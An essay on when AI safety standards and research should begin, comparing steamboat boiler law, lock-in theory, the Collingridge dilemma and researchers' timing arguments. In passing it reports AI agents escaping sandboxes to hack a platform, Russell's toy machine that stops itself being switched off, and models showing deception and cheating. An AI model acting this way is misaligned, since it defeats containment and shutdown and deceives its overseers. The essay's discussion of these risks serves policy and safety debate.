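# Can safety standards develop before the technology they govern has a settled design?

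## What a safety standard is and when a design counts as settled

A safety standard is a shared written rule, either voluntary or required by law, on how to build, test, run or inspect something so that it does less harm. Steam boilers, electrical wiring and aircraft all have such standards, and governments and companies are now writing them for artificial intelligence (AI). People who work on AI safety disagree about when they can usefully start writing these standards. Some think they have to wait until researchers know the final design of advanced AI because, they argue, nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it works. Others would start with today's systems and expect some of the results to carry over to later ones. A third group wants governments to regulate the dangers first and leave rules about construction for later.

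Older technologies offer some evidence, because their engineers, insurers and lawmakers also had to choose whether to wait for a settled design. On 19 October 1881, for instance, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, adopted a standard for electric light wires and lamps before anyone knew which electrical system would win. Whether such a case counts against waiting depends on what safety work means and when a design counts as settled.

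### Research, practice, standard and law

People who argue about timing often don't distinguish between research into how a technology fails, the precautions that makers and users take, written standards, and law. These four can develop at very different speeds, as they did with American steamboats. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) traces how each developed on the western rivers, the Mississippi and its tributaries, where boiler explosions killed many passengers.

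Between 1831 and 1836, a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to run early experiments on boilers, blowing some of them up in a quarry. The institute published the report in its own journal but printed only 500 separate copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. The findings reached a wider public in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long abstracts of them in a report with a print run of 10,000.

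On early steamboats, the main drive shaft powered the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so the pumps stopped whenever the boat stopped. The fires kept burning at the dock, the water level fell, and the heat weakened the exposed metal. Boatmen had noticed that low water and explosions went together, although they could not explain why. In the years before 1852, many of them fitted a "doctor pump", which kept feeding the boiler while the boat stood still.

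In 1838 Congress passed a law that required owners to have their boilers inspected twice a year but gave the inspectors no criteria. The country thus had a safety law with hardly any standard in it. A standard can also come from outside a legislature, as it did when New York insurers produced one in 1881.

All four exist for AI as well, and *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) mentions an example of each. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's internal operations in terms people can follow. Some developers voluntarily publish model cards, short documents that give basic facts such as the type of model and the data behind it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has written a risk management framework for AI, and the European Union's AI Act makes risk management a legal duty for high-risk systems.

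The advice to wait could be right about one of these and wrong about another. An experimenter can learn something by bursting any boiler, but a legislator who wants to bind every boiler owner in the country needs something that all their boilers have in common.

### Three kinds of rule

Rules also differ in how much they depend on a particular machine design. A construction rule fixes materials, shapes or dimensions. In a later steamboat statute, for example, the U.S. Congress prohibited plates more than three-tenths of an inch thick in new boilers whose shells were heated from the outside.

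A performance rule specifies a result that the maker must demonstrate and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. The classic example for boilers is the hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with cold water and raises the pressure above its working level to see whether it holds. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement. Congress, in its second steamboat safety Act, of 1852, set the test pressure at one and a half times the working pressure. For stationary boilers, the Maryland General Assembly required a test pressure at least a quarter higher than the allowed steam pressure.

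A process rule governs conduct, such as inspection, licensing, record-keeping or incident reporting. Under the 1852 Act, federal inspectors could license a steamboat's engineers and pilots. The Act also required the hydrostatic test and made boilermakers use iron plate stamped according to its quality, so a single statute can hold all three kinds of rule. Even one clause can mix them. The Maryland inspector had to visit every year (process) and apply the pressure test at each visit (performance).

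Regulators' own terms for kinds of rules are confusing. Some professionals call a rule "performance-based" if it requires a firm to run a safety management programme, though such a rule prescribes actions and sets no level of performance. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* instead classifies rules by whether they command a means or an end, and whether they target one contributor to the problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). A plate-thickness rule is then micro-means, a pressure test is micro-ends, and a duty to analyse and manage one's own risks is macro-means. These categories do not quite match the three kinds above. They group inspection at fixed intervals with installing a particular valve, since both are specified actions. For the question of timing the two are better kept apart, because inspections every six months can be required whatever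 the machine's design, while a valve has to suit the machine.

The fourth box, macro-ends, covers liability, meaning penalties imposed if the harm occurs. The 1838 steamboat law had such a provision. It made an explosion alone *prima facie* evidence of negligence, enough to establish fault unless the owner could rebut it. The provision is not a safety standard because it contains no instructions on how to build, test, run or inspect a boiler.

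Coglianese and Crum argue that the kind of rule matters when a technology is unsettled, because regulators can prescribe a design or a test only for a fairly stable class of products whose problems have reasonably well-understood causes. In their view, AI meets neither condition. The models differ technically and keep changing, they have too many uses to list, and harm can start in the hardware, the software, the data or the training. Coglianese and Crum therefore favour process rules, under which each firm must look for its own risks and act on them, and outsiders check the work. They allow exceptions for narrow cases, such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can take the same test as any other brake.

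Their argument has two conditions, a stable product and known causes of failure, and the first can be met without the second. On the western rivers, the basic engine had stopped changing by about 1840, but in the debates that led to the 1852 Act, people were still confused about why boilers burst.

### How designs settle

A design is settled when most makers share one basic layout and improve it in small steps. Economists call that layout a dominant design. The idea comes from William Abernathy of Harvard and James Utterback of MIT, who described in the 1970s how innovation changes as an industry matures.

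Utterback's later *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* divides the process into three phases. In the fluid phase, the product is often crude, expensive and unreliable, and it changes quickly. Makers do not yet agree on what a good one is. They often cannot quantify the qualities that matter, and the ranking of those qualities shifts. This makes it hard to write a performance rule, which needs a number. In the transitional phase, at least one design is stable enough to sell in volume. The specific phase begins when a dominant design emerges. Firms then compete on price and build their factories around the product, and even a minor change can force further changes in the product and the production line. Lock-in, the persistence of an early choice because changing it has become costly, begins at this point.

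The Douglas DC-3 airliner is a common example of a settled design. According to extracts from Abernathy and Utterback's 1978 article, reprinted in Technology Review's *The Evolution of Innovation* (2010), no major innovation entered commercial aircraft design from 1936 until jets arrived in the 1950s. Manufacturers stretched and refined the DC-3 concept, and the operating cost per passenger-mile fell by a further 50 percent.

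Anderson and Tushman tested the pattern in 1990 with data on cement from 1888, glass from 1893 and minicomputers from 1958, each up to the early 1980s. After a technical breakthrough came an "era of ferment" in which different versions competed, and then, generally, a single standard, at least where patents were not a significant factor. The breakthrough version never became the dominant design, so a legislator in those industries who wrote the dimensions of the first machine of a new kind into a statute would have fixed the wrong machine. The winning design also lagged behind the best the industry could do at the time, so technical excellence was a poor guide to which design would win.

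They also found that most of the technical progress took place during the eras of ferment. Abernathy and Utterback credited the many small improvements that follow a major innovation with more than half of the total economic gain. These findings are compatible because the first concerns technical performance and the second concerns money, but neither measures injuries. The theory grew out of questions about competition and productivity, and it does not directly establish whether a technology becomes safer mainly before or after its design settles.

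Calling a design "settled" also requires specifying whether the whole machine or its parts are meant. Scholars have had trouble defining dominant designs and identifying them in practice, a difficulty that Murmann and Frenken set out to reduce in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (2006). Part of the difficulty is that a machine is made of other products. Utterback points out that industries form a hierarchy, in which one firm's new product is a component or tool for the firm above it. A machine's layout can therefore stay the same while its parts are still changing rapidly.

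A design can be settled in its general arrangement while its parts are still changing, as happened with the western steamboat. Its dominant design was a simple, high-pressure, horizontal engine with a battery of cylindrical boilers. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues follow, judged that this design had reached its developed form in all essentials by the close of the 1830s. Yet around 1850 builders were still replacing cast-iron boiler heads with wrought iron, replacing try-cocks with glass water gauges, and adding the doctor pump. A rule written in 1845 would therefore have dealt with something settled if it covered the general arrangement of the engine, but not if it covered water gauges. The design was also settled only regionally, since steamboats on the east coast more typically used low-pressure boilers.

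### Four questions for each historical rule

Four questions make the boiler, wiring and aviation rules comparable with one another.

1. Was the design settled when the rule was written?
2. Had a disaster already happened?
3. Did the rule reduce harm?
4. Did the rule survive the next design?

Whether a design is settled should be judged for the specific part or activity that the rule governs. A safety standard needs two dates, one for when it was drafted and one for when it was adopted, because a draft can be older than the accident that gets it passed. The Senate approved the steamboat bill in early 1838, before the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April and killed 151 people. The House acted only after the explosion, so the law was only partly a reaction to it.

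The third question is the hardest to answer. Comparing the number of accidents before and after a rule is not enough, because the amount of use changes. Passenger travel on the western rivers grew more than sixtyfold between 1825 and 1860, from about 31 million passenger-miles a year to more than 1.9 billion, so explosions could have become more frequent while each journey became safer. A falling accident rate is not enough either, because a rule can be credited only with the improvement beyond the existing trend. Langlois and colleagues found that explosions per person-mile were already declining well before Congress intervened.

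For the fourth, a rule counts as surviving only if people still followed it, and had reason to, after the layout changed. A rule can also stay in force through lock-in, because too many factories and contracts depend on it, which doesn't show that the rule is good.

The strongest evidence against waiting for a settled design would be a rule that was adopted before the design settled and before any disaster, that reduced harm, and that makers still followed after the design changed. An early rule that had no effect, or that held makers to an inferior layout, would be evidence for waiting. Most real rules will fall somewhere in between, and a statute containing all three kinds may need a separate answer for each.

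Boilers, wiring and aircraft are a small, non-random sample. They are familiar partly because their standards eventually succeeded, and rules that failed without attracting much notice are less well documented. Records are patchy even for the famous cases. Hunter complained in 1949 that he could not work out how dangerous steamboat travel had been without figures for mileage and passengers, and the rates now available rest on estimates that economic historians made decades later. Rules meant mainly to prevent rare catastrophes are also inherently hard to assess, as the National Academies observe.

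The date at which a design settled is also a judgement made in hindsight. Hunter could see that the steamboat engine had reached its final form by 1839 because he knew what came later, which a builder that year did not. George White, whose 1978 work Utterback cites, contended that observers can recognise a dominant design early, by signs such as its lifting a basic technical constraint without imposing a harsh new one. But rules also change designs, which complicates the judgement even for a perceptive contemporary. The 1852 Act required steam gauges, which sped up their adoption, and inventors took out some 30 patents on them between 1850 and 1860, after almost none before. Where a rule helped to settle the part it governed, a historian who finds the two together cannot assume that the settled design came first.

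## The case for waiting until the design is known

Some researchers favor waiting partly because an early rule could lock in a bad design for the part it governs. Their main reason is that they think nobody can make a machine safe without knowing roughly what kind of machine it will be. Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Robin Hanson have each defended versions of this view about advanced AI for years.

### Mars, turbojets and the year 1000

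Ng helped start the research group Google Brain and by early 2015 worked for the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from that time, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might settle Mars in hundreds of years and then suffer badly from crowding and pollution, he said, but nobody can do anything productive about it now. Translation programs had by then processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence, yet they still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng inferred that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms", and he did not know how to make algorithms safe before anyone had invented them. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he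 repeated the Mars comparison at a conference in March 2016 but did worry about robots taking people's jobs.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was later Meta's chief AI scientist, compares AI to aircraft. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces his fullest statement, in which he argues that worrying now about the alignment of superhuman AI, meaning whether it will pursue what people intend, is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects safety to come from "a process of iterative refinement", as it did for cars and airliners, with errors that may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. Until someone has "a semi credible design", he wrote, "we are discussing the sex of angels". He made the same point about law to the Financial Times in 2023, and Gizmodo reported his claim that regulating AI then would be like regulating jet airlines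 before anyone had invented them. CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous* quotes his threshold, a design that could "rival a cat in terms of learning capabilities".

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued the point in the most detail. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he imagined people in the year 1000 building a scholarly field to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He granted that engineers often study failures that never happen. Before they build a nuclear plant, they ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke, and then they change the plans. But for that "you need a pretty concrete design to work with", because an abstract idea of a plant doesn't specify the parts that could fail.

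None of the three has given up the view, though their reasons have changed. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion from 2015, a participant summarised a talk in which LeCun agreed that important issues would arise once human-level AI came near, and thought people should discuss them but not act yet. In 2026 he still holds that the design is missing. He says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that the field first needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and he said at that year's VivaTech conference that language models offer no path to human-level intelligence, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Yet he no longer speaks as if standards had to wait. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that developing AI is safer than building jets, provided that people set proper safety standards, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발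 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

Ng's reason has changed more. In 2015 he argued that evil AI was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. By December 2023 he was telling a US Senate forum that large companies hyped the fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new entrants (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He repeated the charge in September 2026. It may be true of some companies, but it doesn't bear on whether safety work done now would be useful.

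Those who changed sides include LeCun's two fellow prizewinners. Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times in May 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Yoshua Bengio signed that year's call for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. Forlini (2026) notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is now the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

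### The argument in steps

Without the comparisons, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whether an AI system is safe depends on the details of its design.
2. Nobody yet knows the details of the design that advanced AI will have.
3. Once people know them, there will still be time to act.
4. So most safety work done now will turn out to be wasted, and some of it will mislead.

LeCun and Ng mostly defend the first two premises. Hanson adds the third, that there will be a later chance to do the work. The conclusion depends on this premise, because someone could accept that early work is inefficient and still do it if they expected no later chance.

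Hanson's defence of waiting depends on what he calls lumpiness, or whether progress arrives in a few large jumps or many small steps. Suppose that advanced AI is on average 200 years away. If it could arrive all at once in any year, the chance for next year is one in 200, and Hanson agrees that half a percent is high enough to justify doing something. If progress is smooth, the arrival date might vary by 10 percent either way, which leaves at least 180 years. He thinks the historical record supports smooth progress, because most innovation consists of small improvements and even a long record of each year's best locomotive shows few big jumps. In 2019 he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away.

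In his 2022 essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson also argues that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later, when analysts can see how AI systems do concrete tasks. He gives no rate of return, but at 5 percent a year, $1 million grows to about $1.3 million in five years and about $131 million in a century. The gain from saving is therefore large on Hanson's 2019 timetable, but an analyst who expects advanced AI within a decade has little reason to save the money.

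### Learning by building

The first argument for waiting is that engineers learn what goes wrong by building things and running them. The western boatmen of the 1840s could notice the danger of low water in boilers because they had boilers to run. Another example comes from LeCun's own field. Convolutional networks, a design suited to images, became the leading method for image recognition in 2013, and he says carmakers had built them into automatic emergency brakes within a few years. Europe made the brakes mandatory later, when the law could refer to an existing device with a definite job. He credits the brakes with a 40 percent reduction in frontal collisions, although the 2015 study he cites looked at low-speed rear-end crashes.

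This way of learning works when early failures are small. Hanson himself makes this point about car crashes, saying that each is fairly small and local and kills few people, so people can wait for real crashes before working out how to deal with them. For AI, he considers the big question to be what fraction of problems will not be like that, and he believes the fraction is low. In a later restatement quoted in *While I've written on this many times before*, he adds that a transition to much more capable AI would probably last about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems. Evidence that engineers learn by building cannot establish that forecast about AI.

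### Lock-in

The second argument for waiting is that an early rule may be hard to remove. The economist Paul David described the mechanism in 1985, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, using the typewriter keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, so each new typist or machine made the next choice of QWERTY more likely. David attributed this to three conditions: the keyboard and the typist's skill had to match, the system became cheaper for each user as more people joined it, and retraining on another layout was expensive. Under these conditions, an early lead that owed much to accident could become permanent. As evidence that the market had kept a worse product, David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout repaid the cost of their retraining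 within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the example in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's study badly designed and suspected that Dvorak, who served in the Navy during the war, was involved in it. They pointed to a 1956 government study that found retraining typists on Dvorak's layout no better than giving them more practice on QWERTY. They also argued that if a better standard is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can profit by organising the switch, so a standard that persists may be good enough.

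Their reply weakens the keyboard story more than it weakens the case against early law, because a company can offer customers free retraining but can't exempt them from a statute. Suppose a legislature requires every AI developer to pass a certain test on the text its models produce. Developers hire staff to run the test, auditors build tools for it, and insurers and customers write it into their contracts. Then someone develops a system of the type LeCun is working on, which makes its predictions in an abstract representation and need not produce text. The test doesn't fit that system, and the companies that already hold certificates have little reason to ask for a new test. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports LeCun's warning about "regulatory capture". His warning concerns this last step, in which established companies benefit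 from a rule that keeps others out.

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument, however, requires critics of early law to show both that a rule has lasted and that it kept out something better. The mechanism also works much more strongly on some rules than on others. Developers build tools, contracts and perhaps the model's architecture around a rule about text output. A duty to report serious incidents takes some office staff, and a developer can keep obeying it after changing everything about the model.

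Ng has a different argument, that a bad rule can be worse than no rule even if nobody is locked in. In *Qwen3.7 Max Challenges Google for Third Place*, an issue of his newsletter, he describes US states that require hundreds of hours of training from anyone who wants to braid hair for money. He would rather accept a slight risk of lice or infection for customers than stifle the trade, and most people would agree. But the example works because everyone already knows that the harm is slight, while people disagree about whether that is true of AI.

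### False assurance

A third worry is that a rule may make people feel safe without making them safer. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, shares this concern, though he is no ally of LeCun's. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* reports his warning that "overly prescriptive legislation" may amount to "safety theater". He wants laws to start by making developers disclose information, so that later rules rest on evidence. The 1838 steamboat law, which required inspectors to examine boilers but gave them no criteria, shows that an official inspection may mean little.

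Early research can mislead in the same way. Hanson noted in his restatement that chatbots are especially unlike the systems people fear, which would improve themselves, act across many fields and hide their intentions. A method that works on a chatbot might fail on such a system, and a developer who trusted it would be worse off than one who knew they had no working method. Hanson also worries that false alarms about AI could lead people to ignore a later warning that is correct. He told AI Impacts that enthusiasts have said for 50 years that the time for space colonisation is now, and that people may ignore them when the time does come.

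Each of these examples involves a test or warning whose limits nobody knew or stated. That can happen at any stage of a technology's development. An inspector can misjudge a boiler of a familiar type, and a decade after the design of the steamboat engine had settled, Americans were still confused about why boilers burst. The worry is therefore a good reason to check what a test detects before anyone relies on it, but it doesn't justify expecting better tests merely because the design has settled. Defenders of waiting can fairly answer that this checking requires the finished system. Nobody can yet do that checking for the most capable future models, and a careful developer would have to say so.

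### Does safety always depend on the design?

The first premise is close to true of construction rules, less so of performance rules, and hardly true of many process rules.

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments meant to contain them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He said such incidents were totally preventable. If he is right, some useful safety work did not have to wait for the breakthroughs he expects. Engineers could have prevented this accident by sealing the sandbox and monitoring it properly, without a theory of how advanced AI will eventually work.

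The best reply for someone who favors waiting is that even a sandbox has to suit the system it contains. A sandbox that holds today's agents may not hold a system that can find flaws the sandbox's builders never thought of. Process rules also need specifics, since somebody must decide what inspectors look for and which incidents to report. This reply is strong for inspection and licensing but weaker for incident reporting, because reports are one way to gather the knowledge that inspectors lack.

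### When is a design final?

Waiting for a technology's final design may mean waiting forever. An engineer who declared the airliner finished in 1940, when the DC-3 was in use, would have been wrong within twenty years. But LeCun and Hanson can reply that they asked only for a "semi credible" or "pretty concrete" design, which can exist long before the technology settles.

The lower bar is more reasonable, but it makes the starting date depend on a forecast. LeCun concedes that many people in AI think they already have the right approach and only need to make it bigger. By his own test, those people have a credible design and should be working on its safety now. He thinks they are wrong about language models, so his advice to wait depends on a technical judgement that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several AI companies do not share.

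LeCun, too, makes safety claims about a system he has not built at anything like human level. He says his proposed "objective-driven" system, which plans its actions to meet stated goals, will be safe and steerable. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects engineers to make AI safe by design and compares the level of risk to that of aeroplanes. Making these claims early is consistent with his view, since he has a particular design in mind, but it shows that safety work can begin on a proposal. Other researchers could do the same for several rival proposals at once, though their work on any that weren't adopted would be wasted.

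### Law, research and the time left

Most of LeCun and Ng's arguments against acting early concern law. They don't apply to research, because studying how today's models fail doesn't commit anyone to a design. LeCun also accepted some regulation. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, from 2023, he said he was "all for regulating products" that reach the public, but saw no point in regulating research and development.

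Hanson's objection extends to research, but only to the amount of it. He told AI Impacts that the right number of people working on a problem is "not zero at any time", because someone has to keep checking whether it is time for more people to start. He thought a dozen could be enough, or perhaps 100, and suggested a tracking system to signal when everyone else should begin. He was less bothered by the researchers than by the thousands of people who think only about AI when they think about the future. He wanted more of them to explore other possible futures, roughly in proportion to how likely each one is.

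A tracking system is useful only if its warnings leave people enough time to respond. Transformer points out that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and that California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. Amodei, by contrast, expected powerful AI within one or two years. On that timeline, even modest legislation would come too late. Gradual progress wouldn't remove the difficulty. A reply to Hanson in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* objects that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, expects no sudden jump but still worries that AI systems could seize power. The economist Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, also warns that people may discover the harm only when they can no longer avert it. Hanson would answer that most problems can be noticed while they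 are small, and that he has seen no good reason to think AI's will be different.

Events in 2026 give Hanson's answer some support. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio says that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and the article lists early signs of deception and cheating among the abilities that some leading models have now shown. These signs came before any catastrophe, much as Hanson predicted. But Hanson also said in 2019 that it is always a fine time to work on concrete problems in front of people, and deceptive models and escaping agents are now such problems.

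## The case for starting before the design is known

Waiting makes sense only if people will still have time to act once they know roughly how advanced AI will work. Researchers who favor starting earlier doubt this because a technology becomes harder to change once people depend on it, and because some safety work may take longer than building the system once there is a credible design.

### The Collingridge dilemma

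In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge argued that people can still control a technology early in its life but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent," he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). His example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed how they built cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. When Collingridge wrote, the harms were obvious, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing other things too.

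People on both sides cite the dilemma because each half of it supports a different policy. Those who want to wait can say that a law written in 1908 would probably have dealt with the wrong harms, while those who want to start can point to how little a later law could change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses the dilemma to argue for early AI rules that adapt to new evidence. Adam Thierer, who opposes early controls, agrees that the dilemma supports them but considers this a point against the dilemma. He complains in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) that scholars who reason this way want pre-emptive control but rarely offer a blueprint for it.

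Collingridge recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. He did not want governments to act on early forecasts, because he thought the forecasts would fail. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling find that later writers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his arguments in depth. They list the signs of an inflexible technology that he found in cases such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The data centres used to train the largest AI models arguably show all of these signs, although developers can change the software inside them much faster than anyone can rebuild a power station.

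Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that someone who can't predict the harms can't know how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution. But Croy also thinks that ignorance is seldom complete. People in 1990 had decades of experience with cars, so they could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. The same seems true of AI. Developers already know some of the ways AI systems fail, so they don't have to choose between knowing nothing and acting too late.

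In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser apply Collingridge's remedy to law. They argue that governments have more than one chance to regulate AI, since a legislature can amend a bad rule. But they concede that rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests changing them, which is what worries opponents of early law.

The damage done by delay depends partly on how harm spreads. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in closely connected systems the harms of delay often multiply, while the burdens of early precautions, such as an extra guardrail, often only add up. That supports acting early where harms compound in this way. The case is weaker for an early law if it locks developers into a worse design, because the harm from that can compound too.

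### When an hour of safety work is worth most

Collingridge wrote about controlling a technology, but research raises a different problem of timing because a researcher can start work without binding anyone else. In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* when an hour of work on a threat to humanity's long-term future does the most good.

Ord's main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the less anyone can tell about its form or how to deal with it. Someone who spends ten years on making one kind of AI safe may learn that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

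Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Correcting a movement's direction helps most if it happens early, and training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. Early recruits can bring in others, and Ord guessed that one early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended recruiting, training and choosing priorities first, and leaving most of the research on particular risks to later decades.

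This is much closer to Hanson's advice than people who cite Ord in favour of an early start might expect. But Ord made two exceptions. Some early research is needed to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter, and to persuade other academics to work on it. Some tasks also have what he calls serial depth, meaning that each stage must be finished before the next can begin. Even with more builders, the tenth floor of a skyscraper can't be started before the ninth. Ord was less sure of this factor than of any other, and the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

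Ord's advice also depended on when he expected powerful AI to arrive. He assumed 25 to 35 years to prepare, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. With less time, recruits have fewer years to become useful, and researchers can see the threat more clearly. By Ord's reasoning, anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years should already have moved from recruiting to research. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, he says that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive and that people should spread their work across the possibilities.

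### Preparing for an early arrival

Uncertainty about when a technology will arrive can be a reason to start early. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares work that would help if roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years of the paper's writing with work that would help if it arrived 20 to 70 years after. Almost everyone at the time thought the later period much more likely. But only people already working on the problem could prepare for an early arrival, while a late one would leave decades for others to join. The early scenario would therefore receive less work in total, so each extra year of work on it might be more valuable.

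Cotton-Barratt's model starts from the assumption that, when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the resources people devote to it. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. An extra year is worth an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work that the problem will receive before the deadline. Let *p* be the probability of a scenario and *n* the relevance of work done now. The value of an extra year for the early scenario, divided by its value for the late one, is then:

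(*p* early / *p* late) × (*n* early / *n* late) × (*r* late / *r* early)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra year of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as a year on the later one, even though the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

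A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1 percent increase in the total today is still a 1 percent increase at the deadline. A long wait before the technology arrives then no longer reduces the value of today's effort. That value depends instead on the probability of each scenario and how much work people have already done on it. The medians gave 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the late scenario about 50 percent more valuable than work on the early one.

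The estimates were few and varied widely. Taking the lowest figure for every ratio in the first model gives about 0.12, and taking the highest gives about 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that both scenarios deserve attention and that people may be neglecting the early one. He suggested a possible reason for the neglect, which is that if someone prepares for an event with a 1 percent chance, the work will look foolish afterwards in most of the other 99 cases out of 100, even if it was a sensible precaution.

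This example uses invented numbers to combine an uncertain arrival date with a long task. Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of arriving in 5 years and otherwise arrives in 15. Making it safe takes 10 years of steps that people must complete one after another. Completing all of them before the technology arrives is worth 100 points, and completing half is worth 50.

| Work begins | Benefit if the technology arrives in year 5 (20%) | Benefit if it arrives in year 15 (80%) | Expected benefit | Share lost by waiting |
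|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 100 | 90 | none |
| In year 5 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 11% |
| In year 10 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 56% |

Waiting five years to start loses little of the benefit, but waiting ten, perhaps until somebody has a credible design, loses more than half. Four-fifths of that loss comes from the case where the technology arrives at the later, more likely date. If a half-finished task is worth nothing, the 20 percent chance of an early arrival makes no difference, because nobody could finish in five years. Starting now or in year 5 is then worth 80 points, and starting in year 10 is worth nothing.

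Saving money until analysts know more, as Hanson advises, does not help much in this example, because the extra staff the money would pay for can't do step six before step five.

In the example so far, early work fits the machine that is eventually built. Suppose instead that it has only a one in ten chance of fitting, and that people who guessed wrong find out in year 10 and start again. Starting now would be worth 45 points, against 40 for waiting. Whether a gain of five points justifies ten years of work depends on how bad the harm would be. If large teams could do the steps at the same time, most of the advantage of starting early would disappear. Nobody has shown that AI safety research requires ten years of sequential work, so this argument supports starting early only as a precaution.

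### Theory before deployment

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks engineers need a theory of how to control a powerful AI system before they switch it on. In an online debate with LeCun in 2019, he described a toy model in which a machine's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the machine off, but the machine can prevent this by pressing a button, so the plan most likely to succeed in fetching the coffee includes pressing it.

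This example doesn't depend on how engineers build the machine. Hanson's objection to studying abstract designs is weaker here, because the fault is in the objective, which even an abstract description has to include. However, the example shows only what a perfect planner with that reward would do, and a real system may plan badly or learn some other goal in training.

LeCun answered that no competent engineer would build such a machine without safeguards. Russell also wants safeguards, so they disagree mainly about whether engineers will recognise in time which ones they need. LeCun expects them to find out by building and repairing. The western boatmen worked this way when they fitted doctor pumps, but they learned from repeated explosions, and Russell worries about failures that nobody could survive or reverse.

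LeCun's side also argues that developers must master safeguards to make a capable machine at all. A robot that jumps off ledges or takes itself apart is useless, so its makers will have had plenty of practice at building safeguards before it becomes dangerous. This is plausible for general engineering skill, but those safeguards protect the robot, and its makers could perfect them without learning how to protect anyone else.

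### Betting on present systems

In November 2016 Paul Christiano made a more practical proposal, that researchers work on the assumption that advanced AI will be "prosaic", meaning that developers will build it from known techniques without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. He put the chance of this at more than 10 percent. If that happened, people who had put off safety work until the technology arrived could have been studying its basic techniques all along.

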